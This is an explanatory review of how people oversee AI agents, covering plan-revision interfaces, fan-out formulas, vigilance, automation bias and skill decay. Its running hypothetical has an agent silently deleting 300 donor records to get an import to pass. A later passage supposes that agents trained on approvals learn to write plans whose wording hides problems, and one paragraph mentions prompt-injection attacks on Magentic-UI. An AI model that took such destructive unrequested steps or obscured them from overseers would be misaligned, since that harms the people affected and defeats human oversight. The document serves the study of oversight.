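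If the charity had used such a system, the agent could have deleted the 300 records as part of "import the records". The plan would still have had six steps, so even a perfect comparison of the old and new plans would have given a distance of zero. To catch the deletion, the software would have to compare the agent's actions with the step's description and flag a deletion during an import step.

Three of the 12 participants found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after they had requested the change themselves. The system did not, however, report when an agent adopted a new method within a step.

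### Plan versions in Plover

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around the idea that users should be able to see every revision to the plan. Plover operates programs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Revisions can change only the steps that have not been completed, from a single line to the whole unfinished plan. When a user corrects the agent, Plover shows the current and proposed plans side by side, with a short summary of the differences, and waits for approval. It saves every approved version in a branching history that records why the plan changed, such as a new instruction or a recovery from failure.

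Such a comparison is the most direct cue to a plan change because the overseer doesn't have to remember the old version. But six people who tried an early prototype had trouble with it. One thought the proposed plan was a set of additions to the current one. Another found some of the labels inaccurate and said that different step numbers made the plans hard to compare, as expected from the correspondence problem. A third could not tell how "added" differed from "changed". Others wanted a short summary or a preview of the outcome so that they would not have to inspect every step.

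Venkatesan and colleagues redesigned the interface after these sessions, then tested whether a person could repair failed runs. They first ran 38 tasks in Plover without human intervention, all of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed, and 12 succeeded. The first author then reran the other 26, intervening with a written instruction, a mark on a screenshot or an edit to the plan. Seventeen of these succeeded completely and six improved to a partial success, with an average of about two interventions per task.

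The test shows that an expert can often rescue a run with small corrections. It doesn't show that ordinary users would notice when a correction was needed, and the researchers describe the result as an upper bound. Some of the improvement may also be due to chance. Twelve tasks previously reported as failures succeeded in Plover with no intervention, so a few of the others might have succeeded on a second unaided attempt. The test also didn't separate the effect of the plan comparison from the effects of the other features. Venkatesan and colleagues add that a visible plan may make people too ready to believe the work is going well.

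### Reasons, failures, permissions and retries

Other cues, such as a stated reason for replanning, can reveal a change of plan without a full comparison. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) list questions that a planning system should be able to answer, including "Why do I need to replan at this point?" In their view, a good answer identifies which of the plan's assumptions turned out to be false. For the charity, the false assumption was that records could share an email address. The paper also describes software that lists the facts a plan relies on and sends a notification when one of them changes.

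An answer of this kind explains why the agent needed a new plan but not why it chose this one. The agent could also have asked the charity for second addresses, or looked for a setting that allows shared ones. The answer should therefore also name an alternative the agent rejected. The proposal by Fox, Long and Magazzeni includes worked examples but no test on people. The closest supporting evidence is the RoboLeader experiment, in which reasons helped people reject wrong suggestions. However, those participants had to make a decision each time and knew that a suggestion was waiting.

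A failed step followed by a new method is a cue that software can detect without an explanation from the agent, because it can record both the error and the next action. This cue would have flagged the deletion, which came straight after the failed import. When Plover detects that the agent is stuck, it marks the current step as failed and inserts a labelled recovery step with a short reason. Plover's evaluation did not measure whether this label helps people notice a change. Dissanayake and colleagues tentatively found that programmers caught more silent defects straight after a visible failure, which is some indirect evidence that it could. But agents recover from minor errors all the time, so an overseer who sees the cue at every mistyped command will learn to ignore it.

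Software can also easily detect the first use of a tool or permission by checking a list. Magentic-UI lets users name the websites an agent may visit freely. Before the agent goes anywhere else, the system asks for approval and gives the address, the page title and the reason for the visit. Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake update messages and web pages with hidden instructions, and none succeeded with all the safeguards switched on. This result is evidence that the safeguards work together, but it doesn't show whether people can recognise from a request that the plan has changed. A check for first use also would not have flagged the deletion, because the charity's agent already had permission to edit the file.

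Repeated retries suggest that the current method isn't working and that the agent may soon try another. In early sessions with Plover, most participants struggled to tell whether the agent was making progress when it repeated actions with little visible effect. When Plover detects a repeated sequence of actions, it compares the last three screenshots, and if they are similar, it stops the agent and proposes a different step. It requires both signs because repetition can be harmless and a still screen may only mean that a page is loading.

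This automatic recovery contributed to nine repairs in the expert test and was the only kind of intervention in three of them. Those figures don't show how often the detector would miss a loop or raise a false alarm in ordinary use. A long run is a weaker sign of the same trouble. On one set of web tasks, Magentic-UI took a median of 237 seconds when it failed and 114 when it succeeded. The failed runs probably took longer because it was trying several approaches. The charity's agent needed only one retry, because its first fix worked.

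## How many steps and agents one person can follow

An overseer has limited attention, and noticing a retry or a new step takes some of it. The charity's overseer had to follow only one run of seven steps. Someone who starts several agents at once, or leaves one running for an afternoon, has far more to track. How much a person can follow depends on their memory and alertness, and on how often each agent needs help.

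### Memory, interruptions and vigilance

The psychologist George Miller put the limit of working memory at about seven items in 1956, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan lowered it to about four for cases where people cannot rehearse or group the items. Experience helps people group steps. Someone who has moved many databases can hold "export, back up, map, import" as a single item, while a newcomer has to hold four. There is therefore no fixed limit on how many steps a person can follow, but an unexpected step, such as the deletion, doesn't fit the familiar group and has to be held as a separate item.

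Many organisations keep agent runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. That figure describes current practice but doesn't show that people can follow ten steps.

To keep track of what each of three agents was told, has finished and is waiting for, an overseer must remember nine things. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers who regularly run several coding agents. One "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot", and seven kept text files of decisions and results so they could resume a session.

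People also cannot work on two difficult problems at once, so they have to switch between them, which takes time. In *Interruptions, Distractions, and Attention Management*, St. John lists what a person has to do on returning to a task, including retrieving its goals, regaining awareness and working out what has changed. (A list of missed changes helps with working out what has changed.) The delay is typically a few seconds in simple laboratory tasks but much longer in programming. Parnin and Rugaber studied 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers and found that only 10% resumed coding within a minute, according to the blog post *Stop Multitasking*. The programmers probably spent some of that time reading rather than remembering, but an overseer who returns to an agent has to read too.

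People also miss more when they watch for a long time without a break. In 1948 Norman Mackworth, who was studying the problems of wartime radar operators, had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second, and report the rare double steps. They missed about 15% of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour of a two-hour session. Raja Parasuraman and others later found that this decline is worst when events come quickly and people must compare each one with something they remember. An overseer who checks a stream of actions against a plan read an hour ago is in that position. Unlike Mackworth's observers, the overseer can scroll back but hasn't been told exactly what to look for.

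An overseer with little to do can therefore be as badly informed as one with too much. Overloaded people forget facts about one agent as they take in facts about another. When there is little to do, people get bored, their thoughts wander and they look at the screen less often, so they have no recent picture to compare with when something happens. Someone who sits through a twelve-minute import may know no more at the end than someone who spent those minutes on four other agents. Watching is also tiring, and people in vigilance experiments tend to rate the work as demanding even though they do almost nothing.

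### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study robots call the number that one person can handle the fan-out. The usual formula has two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level. Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and occupies the person for IT of it. The person has no time left when the number of robots multiplied by IT equals the length of the cycle, so

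fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose an AI agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. The fan-out, or the number of such agents one person can manage, is 12/3 + 1 = 5. While the first agent works alone, the person can give 3 minutes to each of the other four and return just as the first needs attention again.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* proposed a slightly different formula in 2004, dividing activity time (how long a robot makes progress after a command) by interaction time. If the agent keeps working while the person deals with it, its activity time is 15 minutes and the answer is again 15/3 = 5. If it stops during those three minutes, the answer is 12/3 = 4. Both answers can describe a person looking after five agents, with four working and one stopped for attention at any time.

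Olsen and Wood tested their formula in competitions where eight people guided simulated robots through mazes. Each person had 18 robots, far more than they could use, and the researchers measured how many were moving on average. People kept 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when the robots could bounce off obstacles and 5.1 when they could plan a way round. With fewer obstacles, people kept 9.1 of the planning robots moving. The researchers could not time interactions directly because much of the interaction happens in a person's head. Instead, they calculated interaction time from the formula and checked whether it was the same for all three kinds of robot, as it should be with identical controls. It was in these two competitions, but not in a third where people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

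The formula assumes that the robots are alike and don't depend on one another, and that adding a robot doesn't increase the time each of the others takes. Olsen and Wood doubted the last assumption, because choosing which robot to help and remembering its situation should both take longer as the number of robots grows. In a fourth competition, the calculated interaction time for the bouncing robots was indeed higher when people had more of them moving.

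Neglect time is also hard to measure in advance. Olsen and Wood tried letting robots run until they got stuck, but this overestimated neglect time because real users stepped in early and assigned only short errands they trusted the robots to finish. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate how long a robot can work by itself from how long the person thinks it can. In their experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. By their account, people fall further short of the possible fan-out as the gap between the robot's ability and the person's estimate of it widens.

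### Time lost before anyone notices

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for help. It may wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. With waiting time (WT), the formula becomes

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

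If each of the agents above waits two minutes before the person notices it, the fan-out falls from 5 to 12/(3 + 2) + 1 = 3.4, or three agents in practice.

The new formula treats waiting as time the operator cannot give to another vehicle. This is fair for waits caused by problems the operator hasn't noticed, at least as Cummings and Mitchell measured them, because they counted only periods when the operator was doing nothing. It seems too strict for waits in a queue, because the operator is then working on another vehicle. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

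In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones through two half-hour missions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Unnoticed waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues and 82 for the interaction itself. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter missions and 72% in the busier ones, so boredom cannot fully explain them, even though the operators were inactive during them. Including unnoticed waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was still 36% when the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

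One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is tentative. Still, designers of agent dashboards could easily make the same mistake.

A fan-out of 5 also keeps the person busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy for more than 70% of the time. Each agent in the example takes 3 of every 15 minutes, or 20% of the person's time, so a 70% limit allows 3.5 agents, even if no agent ever has to wait for the person.

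Warnings can shorten the time an agent waits before its supervisor notices. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) had 21 novices monitor three or six simulated robots. Every five seconds, one robot strayed from its path, then either corrected itself after six seconds or stopped. With six robots, the median participant let two stop in two and a half minutes without warnings, and none with them. With warnings, participants also reacted about as fast to six robots as to three. They thought the robots were more capable when there were six, perhaps because each one strayed less often. The software could warn of every fault because it only had to detect a robot leaving a line on a map.

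### Why AI agents don't fit the formula

Agents built on language models break several of these assumptions. Logs of coding sessions show that their runs vary greatly in length, and an average neglect time hides the queues that form when several agents finish at once. If five agents finish together and each needs three minutes of the person's attention, the last one waits 12 minutes and the average wait is six. Agents working on related tasks also interfere with each other. Eleven of the 14 people Long and colleagues interviewed divided their work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

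A more serious problem is that the overseer can't see when neglect time ends. Olsen and Wood's simplest robot stopped when it hit an obstacle, but an agent that makes a silent defect carries on. Suppose the charity's run takes 40 minutes and the agent deletes the 300 records after ten. If neglect time is measured until the agent stops, it is 40 minutes, which with three minutes of interaction gives a fan-out of 14. If it is measured until the agent needs help, it is ten minutes and the fan-out is about 4. The waiting time has no limit either, because nothing prompts the overseer to look. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people missed most silent defects even when they had only one short function to check.

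Interaction time also grows with the length of the run, because a longer run leaves more to read. Suppose that reviewing a run takes a fixed share r of the time the agent spent on it. Then IT = r × NT, and

fan-out = NT / (r × NT) + 1 = 1/r + 1

Fan-out depends only on r, the review time divided by the length of the run. In the first example, r is 3/12, or 0.25, and the fan-out is 5. If the agent improves and can work alone for 24 minutes, the fan-out rises to 9 as long as a review still takes three minutes. If the review time also doubles, to six minutes, the fan-out stays at 5 and the person can't supervise any more agents than before.

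Reading everything an agent writes would push r above 1. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5.3, so a minute of output takes roughly six to nine minutes to read. But agents spend much of their time waiting for tools. If a model writes for only 26% of the run, as in Blahunka's night of app development, reading the output takes about 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as the run, and the fan-out is about 1.5. The true fan-out should be somewhat higher because some of the output is reasoning that users cannot see, but a person trying to read all the output could still hardly keep two agents busy.

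Overseers therefore skim or sample, and their fan-out depends on how much they leave unread and how much of an agent's work needs review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An organisation that chose between them on accuracy alone could have to do a third more reviewing.

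### People running several agents

Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex agents each user had working at once during a week in June 2026. About 67% of users with organisational accounts and 64% of individual users never had more than one, and most of the others peaked at two. Among OpenAI's own staff, nearly 29% had five or more agents running at once at some point in the week. Staff at the 99th percentile of use ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. These figures measure how many agents people run, which may be more than they follow.

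Eight of the 14 people whom Long and colleagues interviewed also usually ran three agents at once. Each person's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who had given small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions. They often started a second agent while waiting for the first. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, so an agent could sit idle until someone happened to look. This is the unnoticed wait that Cummings and Mitchell describe. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in October 2025 that he could review and accept only one significant change at a time, and that he ran other agents on tasks that added little review work.

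Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a display that works alongside a developer's usual tools. A planning view shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file. A dashboard has a card for each task, and the card blinks when its agent asks a question, hits an error or has been inactive for too long. Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel, spent 20 minutes on each of two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without.

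| Measure | Without | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed" when agents finished or needed me (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress (1 to 7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knew what each agent was working on (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

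Participants completed 63% more tasks per minute with the display. They probably noticed idle agents sooner, since that would help explain the extra speed. Some of the increase in the number of agents may come from the software's default plan, which uses three. The awareness scores are self-ratings, so they measure something close to confidence. Awareness improved least for knowing what each agent was doing, and the two ratings of control did not improve significantly.

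The researchers did not ask participants to review the code, so the experiment cannot show whether they caught more errors. Participants' later comments give some reason to doubt that they would have. Several had kept their knowledge current by checking each session themselves, and they did this less once the dashboard did it for them. One described "giving up my internal representation", and another felt less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. A display that shortens the time agents wait unnoticed may therefore increase the number of agents a person can keep busy but reduce the person's understanding of each one.

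### OrchVis: following goals instead of agents

In *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025), the user follows goals rather than each agent's actions. A user who asks for a trip to San Francisco first sees a short list of goals, such as flight, hotel and itinerary, and can correct them before any work starts. The software turns each goal into conditions that a program can check. A lead agent then divides the work among specialised agents, and the display hides their actions unless the user asks to see them.

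As results come in, the software checks the conditions. If the outbound flight clashes with an evening show, the display flags both goals and opens a panel with the agents involved, possible repairs and the likely effect of each. Only the affected work pauses. Every goal also gets a score based on its hard conditions, which the result must meet, and its soft ones, which are preferences:

score = share of hard conditions met + λ × share of soft conditions met

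The weight λ sets how much soft conditions, or preferences, count toward the score. If λ is 0.5, a result that meets all four hard conditions and one of two soft ones scores 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A result that meets only three of the hard conditions but both soft ones scores 0.75 + 0.5, which is also 1.25. Overseers should therefore look first at OrchVis's separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the goal was achieved.

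Nobody has yet shown that OrchVis helps people. Zhou describes the design and leaves user studies to future work. Indirect support comes from earlier research, which found that the effort of directing separate groups of robots grows at least in proportion to their number, and that users would rather deal with one coordinating agent than with several agents.

The design saves the most attention when the conditions are right, but wrong conditions also make it hide the most. If the charity had set the goal "the new database matches the exported file", the check would have passed and the deletion would have stayed hidden with the other actions. The check would have failed for 240 people if the goal had been "every donor in the old database gets a statement" and the software had checked it against the old database before sending the emails.

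## How automation weakens the awareness of the person overseeing it

Tracking an agent's goals instead of its actions saves attention, but it cuts people off from work that used to keep them informed. If one of the charity's staff had moved the records by hand, they would probably have noticed two first names at one email address before deleting either record. Psychologists call people "out of the loop" when they have stopped doing a task themselves and so are slow to notice, understand or repair a failure.

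### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers often automate a process because they consider its human operator unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this can make the problems with the operator worse. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, and her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, along with the duty to watch the system and take over when it fails.
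2. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary operation.
3. Skills fade without practice. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing the results.
4. Good decisions also depend on knowing the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.
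5. An operator who only watches gets neither the practice nor the current knowledge.

The operator therefore has a job that only someone already running the process could do well.

People can't stay attentive for long when little happens, so an operator can't be relied on to watch the system and call an expert when something looks wrong. Making operators keep a log doesn't keep them attentive, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The skills of the expert they would call fade too. Checking the computer's decisions is also difficult, because engineers automate a decision when a computer can make it faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator can therefore judge only whether the result seems acceptable.

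Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. The charity's agent similarly removed the only visible sign of trouble when it deleted the records that had made the import fail.

Her argument applies to some parts of agent oversight better than others. Speed matters less, because an overseer can usually pause an agent and spend an hour reading, which a pilot can't do. But the overseer has to realise there is a reason to pause. The effect of lost practice depends on what the overseer needs to know. Staff learn from dealing with donors that many are couples, and they will remember this as long as they do that work. But they learn how databases match records by moving data, which the agent now does. Checking decisions in real time is probably harder with agents, which can write faster than people read.

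Bainbridge offered reasoning and examples, not an experiment. She wrote that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training because people rarely have to step in, and she called this perhaps "the final irony."

### When the expert system failed

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Participants chose routes in a simulated driving task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. The study compared five levels of automation, starting with people working alone. At the next three levels, the system advised them, acted if they agreed, or acted unless they objected. At the highest, it did everything. The system then failed, and participants had to choose routes without it.

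People who had worked with more automation took longer to decide after the failure and had lower situation awareness. They had perceived the basic facts as well as people who worked alone, but had poorer comprehension, the second of Endsley's levels, meaning they understood less well what those facts meant for the task.

Distraction and workload are less likely explanations, because participants had no second task and those with more automation did not report a significantly different workload. They probably hadn't stopped looking at the screen either, since their perception should then have suffered too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who has to choose a route compares the options and works out what each fact implies, while someone watching a system choose can read the same facts without doing that work. The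 charity's overseer could have read "remove duplicates" without working out what it implied.

Endsley and Kaber then examined which parts of a task a machine can take over without weakening the person's awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task in which a person, a computer or both could monitor the displays, generate options, select one and carry it out. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen option, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

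Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised awareness, which seems to contradict the earlier experiment. Endsley has since suggested that people sometimes use the attention automation can free up to take in more of the situation. This advantage tends to disappear when they have other tasks, so an overseer who starts an agent to get on with something else is unlikely to benefit. Agents also usually take over all four functions, including carrying out the actions.

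### Complacency and automation bias

People with other things to do check automated systems less often. Complacency means checking a system less than the likelihood and consequences of its failure warrant. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. The charity's overseer would make an error of omission by assuming all was well because no warning appeared, and an error of commission by approving the deletion because the agent recommended it.

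In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

People pay the least attention to reliable systems because checking them seldom reveals anything, while the same time spent on manual work always achieves something. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces, in a computer simulation, the established findings that complacency depends on how much a system's reliability varies and that occasionally handing control back to the person reduces complacency. People tend to monitor better when reliability varies. A visible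 failure may also restore their caution, but the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that this effect can wear off after the system completes a single task correctly.

Results beyond the laboratory tasks are less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings on workload and attention in partly automated cars, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on.

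Checking less is not always a mistake. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the run contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss it would prevent and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes £5 of staff time and finds half of all errors, and an error that gets through costs the charity £2,000. The check pays for itself if p is above 5 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 0.5%. If the agent makes an error in one run in 50, the overseer should check every run. If it makes one in 1,000, skipping this check is reasonable, even though an error will occasionally get through. A missed error is therefore not enough to prove complacency.

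Overseers don't know the true error rate, p. After 100 runs without an error, it could still be 3%, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 100 clean runs. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% with the same confidence takes about 600 clean runs, or about 1,200 if the checks find only half of the errors. Most people will relax long before then. Silent defects also make the record look better than it is, because the overseer counts runs with undiscovered errors as successes.

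### The trade-off between routine work and failure

More automation may improve ordinary performance but make failures worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the taller the tree, the harder it falls". Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

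They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Without ties, it is

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

If performance improves with each of three degrees of automation, all three pairs are in the same order and τ is 1. If it gets worse each time, τ is −1. These were the averages:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
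|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these results. Awareness fell with automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, and the average effect was barely significant. The method was also coarse, because many of the original papers did not report effect sizes. The researchers instead ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, which treats large and small differences alike.

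Agents choose actions, so the most widely relevant finding for them concerns the step from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68 and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. The published results imply that the second figure comes from only two experiments, both by members of the same research team, so the evidence on this important point is still thin.

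Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted that such results would carry over to complex work, because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the effect with licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews followed operating procedures with four degrees of automation. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the loss of coolant.

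The degree of automation did not significantly affect workload or how well crews handled the stuck valve. Awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections ("DOA" is the degree of automation):

- The valve failed, but the automated procedure system did not. A system that helps people manage faults could well improve their response to one.
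- The awareness measure asked operators how important various readings were, not what the readings had been. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failure.

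Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), which weakens the objection about sample size. They have also pointed out that the meta-analysis itself accepted indirect measures of awareness. Endsley agreed with the critics on most points, but she thought the stuck valve was a fair example of the failures that operators meet.

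Endsley also cites a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and classifies 58% of them as involving people who were out of the loop or had poor awareness. Professionals therefore have this problem too. We can't infer from these cases that more automation makes it more common, because they leave out the flights on which automation prevented an accident.

The objection about what failed matters most for agents. In the donor run, the automation itself made the mistake, so the nuclear experiment provides little evidence about whether an overseer would catch it. But many of the laboratory experiments measured how people coped when automation broke down and they had to do the task themselves, and the charity's agent never broke down. Neither side has direct evidence about a system that keeps working but gets something wrong.

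### Do agents degrade their overseers?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to agents and go further, arguing that using agents weakens the abilities that oversight depends on ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Their position paper reviews other people's work and reports no new experiment.

According to one argument, an overseer has to judge the action at each approval prompt as an expert would, remember the plan and earlier actions, and foresee the consequences. This takes slow, deliberate thinking, but a long series of routine approvals encourages quick, automatic judgements. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept overseers' skills in use. As their judgement gets worse, they rely on the agent more and practise even less.

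The argument that automation weakens an overseer's awareness combines two claims. The first is that people lose track of a run while an agent does the work, though they can recover by reading the trace or taking over a few steps. The second is that months of delegation leave people less able to judge any run, however carefully they read. Experiments such as Endsley and Kiris's support the first claim but were too short to test the second.

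Research on agents also gives more support to the first claim. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers became "cognitively distant" from code they had to review and had trouble fixing even simple problems. Users of ParallelPilot told Long and colleagues that they checked their agents less closely once a dashboard kept them up to date. These are signs of weaker engagement, but they don't show whether the developers had become less capable.

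The evidence so far is inconsistent on whether long use of agents damages people's judgement. Frequent users in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues caught about as many silent defects as other participants. In the study by He and colleagues, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether an agent had succeeded. Both studies compared different people at one time, so they can't separate the effects of using agents from differences that already existed. For instance, skilled programmers may use agents more, which would hide a decline.

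Much of the other evidence that Mitchell and colleagues use comes from chatbots. People prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them, and they mistake fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy. An agent's final report could mislead an overseer in the same way, but an overseer also has to follow the agent's actions, whereas a chatbot user only judges an answer. Results from aviation have a different limit. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that researchers established the classic effects of automation by studying trained operators doing well-defined tasks. Even the students in the laboratory experiments learned the task first. It is still an open question whether the effects will be stronger, weaker or different among untrained people using AI for almost anything.

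Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train agents on signals such as whether users approved a plan. Tired overseers are more likely to approve plans that are short, confident and easy to skim, so training would reward agents for writing them, and later overseers would have less to examine. In the donor run, an overseer would probably approve "remove duplicates before import" faster than "delete 300 records so that each email address appears once", so training on approvals could favour the wording that hides the problem.

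Each link in this loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a potential risk, not something they have observed. The loop would be weaker if developers rewarded agents for results that the developers had checked independently. Mitchell and colleagues accept that approvals could be a useful signal if someone audited them independently.

They also reply to critics who expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions across a plan that is still unfolding. This difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did learn, catching more silent defects once they had seen their first results. In everyday work, though, nobody tells an overseer about silent defects,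 so people have little chance of adapting to the ones they never discover.

Other critics expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, or expect agents to become so well aligned with people's wishes that they won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but say people still need judgement and energy to use them. They think aligning agents that well would depend on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

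### Evidence that skills fade

The clearest evidence that experts lose skill after working with AI comes from medicine. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

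This is close to what Bainbridge predicted, since the skill is noticing something unusual on a screen. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. The AI worked alongside the doctors, marking images for them. An agent that does the whole task might reduce practice even more, but the study did not test one.

People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In an experiment reported by Shen and Tamkin in January 2026, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill an overseer needs most. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas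 tended to do better than those who had it write the code, although participants chose their own approach.

The assistant in this experiment answered questions in a chat window and did not act by itself. The test also measured what people learned in one session, not what they lost over months. A study of essay writing that Mitchell and colleagues cite is harder to interpret. It found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote with a language model, but this may be partly because they had less work to do at the time.

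Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose successors would never learn the same skills. The charity could face the same problem. A data manager who has moved records by hand may know to ask how an agent decides which ones are duplicates, but a successor who has only approved an agent's migrations may not think to ask.

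## Approving single actions, approving plans and watching execution

How much that successor learns from each migration depends partly on when the agent's software involves a person. The software can ask for approval of every action, ask for approval of a plan before the work starts, or let the agent run while the overseer watches and interrupts if something looks wrong. Claude Code supports all three. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in manual mode stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

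Each method would have given the charity's overseer different information:

| Method | What the overseer could perceive | What it helps them understand | What it helps them anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The exact command that deletes the records, before it runs | What this command does | Its immediate effect |
| Approving the plan | Six steps, with no deletion among them | How the steps depend on one another | That the emails follow the count check |
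| Watching the run | The failed import, then the deletion | What prompted the deletion | The next step, if they remember the plan |

Only an approval prompt would have forced a pause before the deletion. But the command would have contained no reference to couples, and the overseer would already have approved several harmless commands. The plan would have shown how the steps fit together, but the overseer would have approved it before the import failed. Software that requests approval again when the plan changes, as Magentic-UI does, could have shown the new step next to the emails that depended on it. Someone watching the execution could have connected the deletion with the error that led to it, but would not have had time to stop the deletion.

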